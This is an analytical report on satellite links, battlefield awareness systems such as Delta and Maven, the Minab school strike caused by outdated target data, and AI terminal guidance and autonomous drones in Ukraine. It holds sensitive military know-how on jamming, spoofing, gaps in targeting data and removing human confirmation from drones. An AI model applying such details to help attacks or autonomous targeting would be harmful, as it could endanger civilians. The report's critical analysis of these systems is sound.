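The clearest effect was on the drones that had carried the terminals. In January, Rubicon published video of strikes 26 to more than 70 km behind the front. After February 4, it kept posting videos of strikes but stopped giving detailed locations, and The Insider found no more videos of attacks deep in the rear. Rubicon may have had other reasons to withhold locations, but Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniyas attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared.

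### What Russia used instead

On the ground, Russian troops went back to radios, field telephones and cable. By February 9 the army had begun mass deliveries of terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites, according to OSW. Soldiers complained that the Yamal dishes were bulky and expensive, lost the signal when wind moved them, and could barely send a message. A Ukrainian military expert told The Insider that the large dishes often gave away the position of company and battalion command posts.

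Some Russians tried to get back onto Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals. Ukrainian officials said others blackmailed the families of prisoners of war into registering them. Ukrainian hackers set up a fake registration service, took payment, and collected data on 2,420 Russian terminals, including locations, which exposed some of the units trying to reconnect.

For strikes, Russia turned to mesh networks, larger "mothership" drones that carry small ones closer to their targets, and glide bombs. These could replace only part of what Starlink had provided. A mesh needs many suitably equipped drones flying at once, and the Institute for the Study of War doubted that Russia could match the number of precise strikes it had made in January. The institute expected Russia to need at least six months to recover some of that capability. The commander in Welsch's account thought makeshift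 replacements might take one or two months, but equally efficient ones would take three to five years.

Russia's longer-term answer is Rassvet, its own network of low-orbit satellites. On November 6, nine months after the cut-off, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence believed Russia was already using Rassvet over Ukraine. A week later, *Russia's Starlink rival falls short* (Murdoch, 2026) reported that the same agency said none of 30 Rassvet satellites had reached its planned orbit. Both claims could be true, because a few dozen satellites can provide a useful but intermittent connection. Each low-orbit satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so uninterrupted drone video requires far more of them.

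Evidence that Rassvet serves weapons as well as headquarters is recent. In early December, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding satellite equipment in a Molniya strike drone, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations*. By then a third batch of satellites was in orbit (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*). Ukraine can't ask a friendly company to turn this network off. Beskrestnov had said Ukraine had six months to develop electronic warfare against it and warned that time was running out.

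### The limits on Ukraine

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite connections when they flew too fast. Many relied on Starshield, a military service using Starlink technology that SpaceX provides under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon. On the morning of October 14, Ukrainian commanders reported that drones lost contact above 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to 60–80 km/h before rising again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Crews had to keep testing how fast they could fly. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

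Kuragina (2026) reports in *Tethered to Starlink* that the monitoring project Oko Gora recorded 71 percent fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day of the limits than its daily average for the previous month. A single day's count can fall for other reasons, such as weather. If the project works from strike videos, the disruption may also have left it fewer videos to count. Still, the drop was large, came on the day the limits began, and fits the commanders' reports.

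Slower strike drones are easier to shoot down, and a speed limit can make an interceptor drone nearly useless. An interceptor limited to 160 km/h can't chase down a Shahed flying at 180 km/h, and Russia's newer jet-powered models are much faster.

Service returned on October 24. Ukraine's defense ministry measured stable connections at speeds above 400 km/h, according to Blann and Morton (2026), in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*. On November 12, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the limits were back and covered the whole front line and the occupied territories, according to The Straits Times' *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (2026). On November 24, he said that SpaceX was still restricting the service, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian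 forces, undermining air defense*.

It remains unclear who ordered the limits. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the White House had directed the Pentagon to restrict the service, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction". President Trump said he had not made the decision and Musk was not to blame, while the secretaries of state and defense denied that the administration was involved. The Telegraph reported that Musk had started the restrictions himself. A malfunction could explain one night of disruption, but it is a less convincing explanation for thresholds that changed from day to day and limits that returned in November. The first episode also came as Washington was reportedly pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil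 refineries.

Ukraine's use of Starlink had been restricted before. According to The Insider, Musk ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's Kherson offensive in 2022, reportedly because he feared a nuclear response from Russia, and Ukrainian naval drones near Crimea also lost service. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting the use of Starlink to control attack drones. Under a Starshield contract, which was supposed to make military use more dependable, the government can also restrict the link, and a user at the front may be unable to tell whether SpaceX or the government did it.

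### Two dozen boats off California

In August 2025, the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when Starlink failed worldwide. About two dozen boats lost contact and sat in the water for almost an hour. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) describes the incident, citing internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. The boats were part of a program meant to give American commanders more options in a war with China.

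The Navy had already had trouble with Starlink in April 2025, during tests with several boats and flying drones. Controlling so many vehicles took so much data that Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection. "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load," the Navy wrote in its safety report. The Navy also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In the weeks before the August outage, intermittent connection losses disrupted another series of tests for reasons that were not immediately clear.

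A shared link can fail under load without any fault or jamming. Suppose it can carry 100 units of data a second and each vehicle needs 8 for video and status reports. Twelve vehicles need 96 units, which the link can carry. Twenty-four need 192, so each gets about half of what it needs, and the operators lose picture quality or whole feeds.

Reuters calls the boats autonomous but doesn't explain why they stopped. One likely reason is that they relied on human operators more than the word "autonomous" implies. The April report refers to the data needed to *control* the vehicles, and a boat that steers itself between waypoints may still need a person to assign its next task, watch for other ships, or approve a change of plan. If so, the boats were autonomous only in the loose sense in which the word is commonly used in Ukraine.

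The boats may also have stopped because their designers programmed them to stop when they lost the link, even if they could have continued alone. That is a sensible response for a test near a busy coast, much like the "safe stop" of a ground robot. In a war, commanders could change this instruction, although they would then have to accept boats that nobody can recall. Changing it won't help if the boats can't do their job without an operator.

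The number of boats that stopped together matters as much as why they stopped. If each of 24 boats had a separate link that failed independently one percent of the time, all 24 would almost never fail at once, but a single fault in a network they all share can disconnect every boat.

### Jamming Starlink

Since losing its own access to Starlink, Russia has tried to jam it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's newest drones don't need Starlink* describes a group of trailers with dishes that Russian forces have placed along supply roads in occupied territory. Beskrestnov estimated that one such system costs $1.5 million and could disrupt Starlink over 20 square kilometers.

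If that area is a circle, it is about 5 km across. Protecting a 100 km road would then take at least 20 systems, or $30 million of equipment, to stop drones that cost far less. The jammers also transmit so strongly that Ukraine can easily find them, and one Ukrainian regiment recently struck two. Drones that can finish an attack by themselves are less vulnerable to this kind of jamming.

The article gives no count of drones the system has brought down, so its results could be better or worse than this suggests. Ukraine's experience also suggests that the terminals are hard to jam. Before the whitelist, Ukrainian units spent resources destroying Russian terminals, according to a brigade spokesperson cited by the Institute for the Study of War. They would have had less reason to do so if the terminals had been easy to jam.

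### For and against one commercial network

Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, argues that the benefits of Starlink outweigh the risk of an outage in a future operation. The service is cheap, already exists and works almost everywhere. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies adds that without Starlink, the US government would have no access to a global communications network in low orbit. Starlink has so many satellites that an opponent would have to destroy a large number of them to shut it down.

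Having thousands of satellites protects users against the loss of some of them, but not against a fault that affects the whole network or a decision to cut someone off. The August outage was a network-wide fault, and both armies in Ukraine have experienced deliberate cutoffs.

Democratic lawmakers have warned against relying on a single company controlled by one man for crucial military services. In 2024 Mike Gallagher, then a congressman, wrote to Musk that he was concerned SpaceX was withholding service from American troops in Taiwan, possibly in breach of contract. SpaceX disputed this, and Reuters could not establish whether the troops have since received service. The United States also depends on the company for launches. In March 2026, the Space Force moved a GPS satellite to a SpaceX rocket because of a problem with a competitor's rocket. It was the fourth such change.

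The Pentagon did not answer Reuters' questions about the boat test. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems for its broad network". That may well be true of the department as a whole, but the boats had no working backup that day. A second system helps a weapon only if the weapon carries the equipment to use it, and the system has enough capacity and doesn't share the fault that stopped the first.

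The United States may have more providers to choose from as SpaceX's competitors grow. Amazon agreed in April 2026 to buy the satellite company Globalstar for $11.6 billion, though SpaceX remains far ahead in low orbit. Ukraine has fewer options. Kuragina finds no full replacement for Starshield and expects an independent network to take years to build. She thinks it more realistic for Ukraine to combine several kinds of link with more autonomous drones.

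## How battlefield awareness systems depend on their data feeds

A satellite link that lets a pilot steer a distant drone can also carry the drone's video to headquarters, so Russian commanders lost part of their view of the battlefield in the Starlink cut-off. Commanders on both sides increasingly get that view from battlefield awareness systems, which merge reports from many sensors. AI can analyze those reports much faster than people can, but the resulting picture is only as complete, current and accurate as the data the systems receive.

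### From sensor to order

Ukraine's battlefield awareness system, Delta, began in 2017 as a digital map. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, traces it to Aerorozvidka, a volunteer drone reconnaissance group. In 2022 only some brigades used Delta, and soldiers often moved information between programs by taking screenshots. It didn't reach all of Ukraine's defense forces until August 2025.

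The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, came out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The data company Palantir then became the main contractor.

Delta and Maven both start by collecting data. Delta takes in drone video, satellite images, sound from microphones, and written reports from artillery observers and intelligence units. A text analysis tool called Griselda adds intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages, according to CSIS. Maven can also use radar and infrared images, mobile device locations, and social media posts, according to the newsletter article *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. In 2024, US Central Command, which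 runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for its version of Maven, and the number has since grown.

The data then have to reach the software. Ukraine processes tens of terabytes of surveillance data a day. Even ten terabytes a day averages nearly a gigabit per second, and much of the data comes from near the front, where links are least reliable.

Next, the software merges reports that appear to describe the same object. It matches them mainly by position and time, so an error in either can produce a wrong count. Suppose a drone and a radar each report a vehicle, at positions 200 meters apart. The software could count one vehicle as two, which exaggerates the enemy's strength, or merge two vehicles into one, which hides one of them.

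AI models search the images for objects such as tanks and aircraft. Maven puts a yellow box around each possible target and outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue. A user who selects a target gets a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, showing the distance, fuel and time each would need. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, this previously took eight or nine separate systems.

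Delta divides similar work among modules. Vezha handles drone video, Target Hub follows each target from detection onward, and Mission Control assigns drones and keeps their missions from conflicting. In both systems, orders also travel over a network, so a broken link can delay them as well as the reports.

Palantir says Maven's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS uses that figure to estimate roughly 80,000 in 2026. The estimate relies on the growth rate Palantir reports, and some of those users may rarely log in.

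### What AI speeds up

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that people once spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. In the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. In Ukraine, a program called Armor is meant to cut the time it takes to coordinate artillery and tank fire from more than 25 minutes to between five and seven.

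These gains affect only part of the delay between seeing a target and hitting it. The age of the information when the weapon arrives is

$$t_{\text{total}} = t_{\text{stored}} + t_{\text{sent}} + t_{\text{analyzed}} + t_{\text{decided}} + t_{\text{flight}}$$

AI mainly shortens the analysis and can help with the decision. If a report waits 20 minutes for a jammed link and people take another 25 minutes to process it, the information is 45 minutes old before the weapon is launched. Cutting the processing to five minutes reduces that to 25, but faster analysis alone cannot bring it below 20. Data can also spend years in storage before it is used.

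CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," which may be true when its data feeds are good. If the feeds are bad, faster analysis leads people to wrong conclusions sooner and may leave them less time to notice the errors.

### Missing, delayed, false and outdated data

Users easily notice when a video feed goes black, but not when a map is missing data. An area without icons may be empty or unobserved, and the two look the same unless the map also shows sensor coverage. Russian jamming of satellite navigation has also degraded the tracking of friendly units, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. If a unit disappears from the map, an artillery crew may assume that its location is empty.

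Delayed data were true when the sensor recorded them. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 m/s and the last report of it is three minutes old. It can now be anywhere within

$$r = vt = 10 \times 180 = 1{,}800\ \text{meters}$$

of its icon. That is a circle of about 10 square kilometers, and after six minutes it grows to about 41, because the area increases with the square of the delay. Roads and rivers usually narrow the search, but the icon itself looks as exact as it did at the start. The user can see the problem only if the map shows when the sensor saw the vehicle, which may be well before the report arrived.

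Old reports can also arrive in a batch when a jammed link recovers. Software that sorts them by arrival time may then replace a newer position with an older one. Sorting by observation time avoids this but needs accurate clocks. At the start of the war in Ukraine, both armies relied on satellite navigation to synchronize their digital maps and command systems. An opponent who interferes with satellite navigation can therefore disrupt the time on a report as well as the position.

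False data, such as those from a decoy, a false radar echo or a spoofed position, are harder to notice because they add something plausible to the map. For example, a drone with a spoofed position may film a real tank, which the AI identifies correctly and with high confidence but maps in the wrong village. A conflicting report from another source may expose the error, but not if both sources make the same mistake, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

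Outdated data were accurate and arrived on time, but the facts changed after they were stored. These errors are often the hardest of all to notice, particularly for buildings. The next image will show an empty field if a tank has driven away, but if a barracks has become a clinic, it will still show a building at the right coordinates, which a hurried analyst may take as confirmation that it is still a barracks.

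### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after one month at 13,000.

That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day, but only about 410 a day for the rest of the month. The rate probably fell partly because planners had prepared much of the first day's list in advance. In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) mentions "preselected lists of targets" for the initial strikes. Senior officials said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. For targets already on a list, Maven probably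 helped more with matching them to weapons than with finding them, and the underlying data could be much older than the war.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a proposed target is legitimate. In one day, a team of 20 working around the clock would have about 29 minutes of labor for each of 1,000 targets, while a staff of 2,000 would have 48 hours. Central Command presumably had far more than 20 people reviewing targets, but when software replaces staff, fewer people are left who might question an entry.

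### The Minab school

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026).

The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once been part of the base. Sometime between 2013 and 2016, workers put up a fence between the two, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt, according to Just Security, a website on security law. By February 2026, publicly available satellite images showed that the building was in civilian use. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled it as part of the base, and Central Command officers reportedly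 used those data to set the coordinates for the strike without checking them against current images.

Kaine cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the building's status as early as 2019, but officials kept revalidating it as a military target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, describes two central failures: officials missed an analyst's note, and their computer systems did not exchange information. Without the information in the note, the outdated label stayed in place.

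According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The pace of the first day doesn't fully explain why the intelligence wasn't re-verified, since the building had been on a target list for years.

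None of these accounts alleges that Iran jammed or spoofed anything. Minab is evidence that stale data can cause harm even when no opponent is attacking the links.

The role of AI is less clear. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes given in press reports, but also cites former officials who say the AI systems largely performed as programmed. The Decoder writes that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS describes a more limited role for Claude and says separate computer-vision models label objects in the images.

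The press accounts of outdated data could be right even if Maven did not malfunction, because software that works as designed can still pass on a wrong label. Maven's map outlines schools in blue, but presumably only if its data identify them as schools.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, a US official told CNN. Analysts had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week of the strike, but as of early July the Pentagon had not requested the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The official said the separate investigation replaced this stage and the delay arose because the failures went back years. Other sources objected that both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time. They also said Central Command had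 let only a handful of officers see the interviews, which might have helped commanders still launching strikes.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure from Congress in mid-July, and Kaine asked for answers by August 14. Until the findings are public, the details depend largely on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another agency. The basic claim that the data was outdated is better supported, because The New York Times and CNN both reported it from the preliminary inquiry. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using such data shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

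### Audits and tests of the American joint network

Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to fix failures such as an analyst's note never reaching the people choosing targets. Its program, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is meant to connect the sensors and command systems of all the US services and their allies. Maven is now central to it. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent budget program. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion in 2027 funding for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

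According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress toward them. It also found that the services were duplicating each other's work, that restrictive rules limited how they could use data, and that there was "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned." The lack of awareness matters for electronic warfare because a test that exposes a weak link is of little use if the next team never hears about it.

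These findings are mostly about management. Neither they nor the Scarlet Dragon result, which compares speed and staff numbers, establishes how much of the shared picture would survive an attack on the network. More direct official evidence comes from narrower cases, such as Starlink's trouble serving many vehicles in the Navy's boat tests and the weak links between air defense systems that the Defense Science Board found after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

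Kostiuk and colleagues find that large Russian jamming campaigns degraded parts of Ukrainian command and control but did not cause it to collapse. They credit the large number of Starlink terminals, and also find that Ukrainian forces have adapted their software and working methods for weak or broken connections.

### Working through an outage

Kropyva, a tablet program that Ukrainian artillery crews use for maps and firing calculations, works offline or over a weak connection. But when a crew's link fails, its map stops receiving updates, and two crews that lose contact with each other may soon have different information on their maps.

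Processing data near the sensor reduces the amount of data the link must carry. Suppose live video takes 4 million bits a second, and a short report of a vehicle's type, position and time takes 2,000 bits. One second of video then uses as much capacity as 2,000 reports. If a drone analyzes its own video and sends only reports, they may get through a link that is too slow for the video.

When a drone identifies targets on board and sends only the result, staff at headquarters can't see the camera's images. If the software mistakes a crane for a missile launcher, they receive the word "launcher" and have no image to check it against. The small, cheap chips on drones also limit the size of the AI models they can run. CSIS notes that target-recognition models need a continuous supply of new data as opponents change their camouflage and decoys. Even a drone that needs less data during a flight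 therefore depends on people to collect data and update its software between flights.

### Adding different kinds of sensor

Several types of sensor can cover for each other's weaknesses, but extra sensors help much less if they share a network. If each of three sensors misses a target 20 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8 percent of the time, because $0.2^3 = 0.008$. But if all three report through one link that is down 10 percent of the time, the target goes unreported about 11 percent of the time, almost entirely because of the link.

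Commanders can also use a second sensor to check the first, which reduces false targets but increases missed ones. If two of those sensors must both detect a target before commanders accept it as real, they will confirm only 64 percent of real targets. More sensors also mean more equipment to buy, more data formats to reconcile and more conflicting reports to settle.

Acoustic networks are useful against drones that emit little or no radio signal, including those controlled by fiber-optic cable. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukrainian firms have combined microphones that pick up motor and propeller noise with infrared lights that help cameras see a drone about a kilometer away. A microphone emits no signal that an opponent could use to find it, but it still needs a link to send its data. One Ukrainian acoustic system, Zvook, feeds into Delta.

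The main limitation of acoustic stations is their short range. A station that covers a radius of one kilometer watches about three square kilometers, so covering 1,000 square kilometers would take more than 300 stations, each with its own power supply and connection. Larger drones are louder, so fewer stations are needed to detect them, but wind, traffic and gunfire can mask drones of any size.

Sound also adds a delay. It travels about 340 meters a second, so noise from a drone five kilometers away takes nearly 15 seconds to arrive. A Shahed flying at 180 km/h covers more than 700 meters in that time. The delay matters little when warning a town, but an interceptor crew needs a more recent position.

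### Marking the age of data

A map can show how old each report is, for example by fading its icon over time. This helps most with delayed data, which otherwise look current. How quickly the icon should fade depends on the target, since a report of a moving truck may be useless within minutes, while the reported position of a bridge will probably still be correct a year later.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them. In the Minab case, however, officials reportedly bypassed such a feature. Warnings also lose their effect when there are too many. A database with thousands of old entries can produce thousands of alerts, and people who have to clear them quickly may stop reading them.

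Software could instead block any target whose data are too old. But after an hour of jamming, a strict limit might remove every vehicle from the map, including some that soldiers could still see from their trenches. Commanders would then want a way to override the limit, which would bring back much of the original problem.

A recent date on an entry can also mislead. Officials kept revalidating the Minab building while its label stayed wrong. If a revalidation confirms only that a building is still standing, the entry looks more current even though no one has checked who uses the building.

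## Onboard targeting as a response to jamming

A radio-controlled drone is most likely to lose its control link in the last kilometer or two, when the pilot needs it most. Both armies in Ukraine have responded with software that lets a drone finish an attack without the link. A person still picks the target for most of these drones. A few reportedly pick their own, and one of those killed three civilians in July 2026.

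### From the pilot's choice to impact

The pilot flies the drone to the target area by radio and searches the video for a target. Once the pilot marks one, the software locks on by finding the same object in each new image and steering the drone toward it. From then on, the drone needs neither commands nor satellite navigation, as long as the target stays in the camera's view.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone company. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving. After a red flash on the screen confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, followed the car by itself. The company's software takes over for the last 500 meters, which a drone flying at 60 km/h covers in 30 seconds.

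According to CSIS, some Ukrainian systems still let the pilot make small corrections while the link holds. If the link fails, the drone continues toward the object it is tracking.

Onboard targeting helps more against jamming when the pilot can lock on farther from the target. In the earlier example of a pilot and an equally powerful jammer 11 km apart, the jammer's signal is 441 times as strong as the pilot's when the drone is 500 meters from the jammer, but only about 20 times as strong at 2 km. An early lock avoids the strongest interference, but the link still has to work until the pilot has found the target.

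Some Russian jammers protect a single vehicle or position and reach only 200 to 300 meters, according to CSIS, so a pilot can lock on from 500 meters while the drone is still outside their range. Others cover much larger areas. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian drone executive who said Russia had placed jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. Some drones can hold their height, speed and direction through a jammed area, which helps if the link returns on the other side, but the pilot still has to find a target.

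### Tracking a target or choosing one

A drone that tracks a marked target and a drone that searches for its own may use similar software, and both can attack without a working link. The Pentagon's directive treats a drone as semi-autonomous if a pilot has marked the target, and as an autonomous weapon if the software picks the target from a list of target types.

Terminal guidance can develop into automatic targeting. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, described to CSIS a five-stage plan in which terminal guidance is the first stage and automatic targeting is the third. The company hopes that a pilot will eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map, and the drone will find the target, bomb it and fly home in radio silence. Azhnyuk told NPR that his drones were "very far from a Terminator kind of scenario", and his staff said that people select the targets,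 but these statements describe the current product rather than the plan.

Recognition software can outline possible targets on a pilot's screen and wait for the pilot to confirm one. If a developer removes the confirmation step, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon but looks the same from outside.

### The 70 to 80 percent success rate

In the best-known estimate, CSIS reports that onboard guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. CSIS based its paper on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The paper describes no trial behind the figures, and many of the people interviewed were fighting the war or selling the equipment.

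The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Elsewhere in the paper, CSIS gives a success rate of 10 to 15 percent for most cheap FPV missions and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. If the software raises both rates to about 75 percent, an average pilot becomes at least five times as likely to succeed, but a highly skilled one only about twice as likely. CSIS's summary puts the improvement at three to four times, which fits only the upper end of its own starting range.

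Onboard targeting may also change what counts as success. Operators expect the software to hit within a "reasonable radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where the armor is weakest. A skilled pilot might hit less often but destroy a larger share of the targets he hits.

In the statistics Jajcay kept on his drone team, about 37 percent of sorties failed because of jamming or other interference, and 43 percent succeeded. If onboard guidance had prevented all the interference losses and the drones it saved had done as well as the rest, the success rate would have risen to roughly 68 percent, the rate among sorties not lost to interference (43 out of 63). To reach 70 to 80 percent, the software would also have to prevent other failures, such as pilot errors and links lost behind buildings.

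Onboard targeting probably also prevents some failures that jamming doesn't cause. The software isn't affected by video delay or fatigue, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. The higher success rate therefore doesn't measure resistance to jamming alone.

CSIS also reports that crews can often achieve their aim with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is largely another way of stating the increase in success rate. If a fraction $p$ of drones succeed, a crew needs an average of $1/p$ drones per success, which is about eight at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

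An army doesn't need such a large improvement to justify buying the software. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS. At the higher price, it adds about 29 percent to the cost of a basic $350 drone, so it pays for itself if the success rate rises from 20 to 26 percent. Large orders are therefore good evidence that onboard guidance helps, but they don't confirm the makers' figures.

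### From trials to wide use

Russia began using image recognition on its Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armored vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year.

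In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to lock on and the software had trouble following moving targets. Both armies had put their effort into fiber-optic drones, which were simpler and already worked.

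*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range Ukrainian drones to 2025. Longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, and from that spring they attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the front. In January 2026, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarizing a New York Times report, reported that both sides were using drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own.

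People who work with the technology were more reserved. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard said the army was "deep into practical battlefield autonomy", meaning tracking, navigation aids and terminal guidance. Another developer in the National Guard said both sides had the technology to go further but did not yet use it widely.

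By October, dozens of Ukrainian units were flying The Fourth Law's drone, according to NPR. Ukrainian soldiers in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) said that people still decided whether to attack.

None of these accounts gives the share of drones that carry the software, so "wide use" could mean anything from a common option to standard equipment. The performance figures also come mostly from people with an interest in the results.

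| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Success rises from 10–20% to 70–80% | People interviewed by CSIS, including officials and makers |
| Software recognizes targets from 1 km on average in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions | People interviewed by CSIS |
| FPV cameras can't recognize targets at 500 meters | A Ukrainian maker in May 2025, via the Institute for the Study of War |
| Software identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty | The founder of a German company that works with Ukraine, via Euromaidan Press |
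| AI regularly misses targets that human pilots see | A Ukrainian drone forces officer, via Euromaidan Press |

The claims about distance conflict, though different conditions may explain part of the gap. A good camera in clear weather may pick out a tank at 1 km, while a cheap one can't pick out a car at half that distance. The 500 meters in NPR's demonstration is closer to the lower figure, even though the demonstration took place more than a year later and the company chose the conditions.

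### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 10, 2026) reported a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, searched for targets with onboard AI, and killed Russian soldiers without a human involved in the final decision.

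The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He may have wanted to advertise what Ukrainian industry can do, but he also had a reason to keep quiet, since Ukraine officially does not field such weapons. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with its large-scale use of terminal guidance. The test is plausible because having ten drones search a small area where only enemy soldiers are expected is a fairly simple version of the task. But no public footage, wreckage or second witness supports the account.

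An earlier case may have occurred in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones able to attack without a data link had been used there in 2020, although it did not establish that they had killed anyone by themselves.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, is stronger. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station there and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation that identified the drone as autonomous. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian investigators examined this drone and others like it and found cameras and small computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator.

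The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have steered it or called it off. A drone that follows stored images to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, so the missing antenna doesn't establish that this drone chose its own target. The evidence that it did comes from its unencrypted computer. Ukrainian experts said the computer held images of the terrain along the route and code listing the types of object the software could recognize and attack.

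Ukrainian officials and experts supplied almost all of this. The Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but its reporters photographed the computers in two others, and the manufacturer confirmed that it had made them. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deaths, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported them over the city. Fragments of many drones are much harder to fake than one person's account of a test.

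Meduza and Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, both describe the drone as fully autonomous, but that is open to argument. Investigators believe that an operator directed it to this particular gas station and that the software then looked for propane tanks. If the operator chose the station as the target, the software may have chosen only which part of it to hit. If the operator merely sent the drone somewhere it was likely to find tanks, the software selected the target. The directive's definition could support either reading because it depends on what the operator meant to attack.

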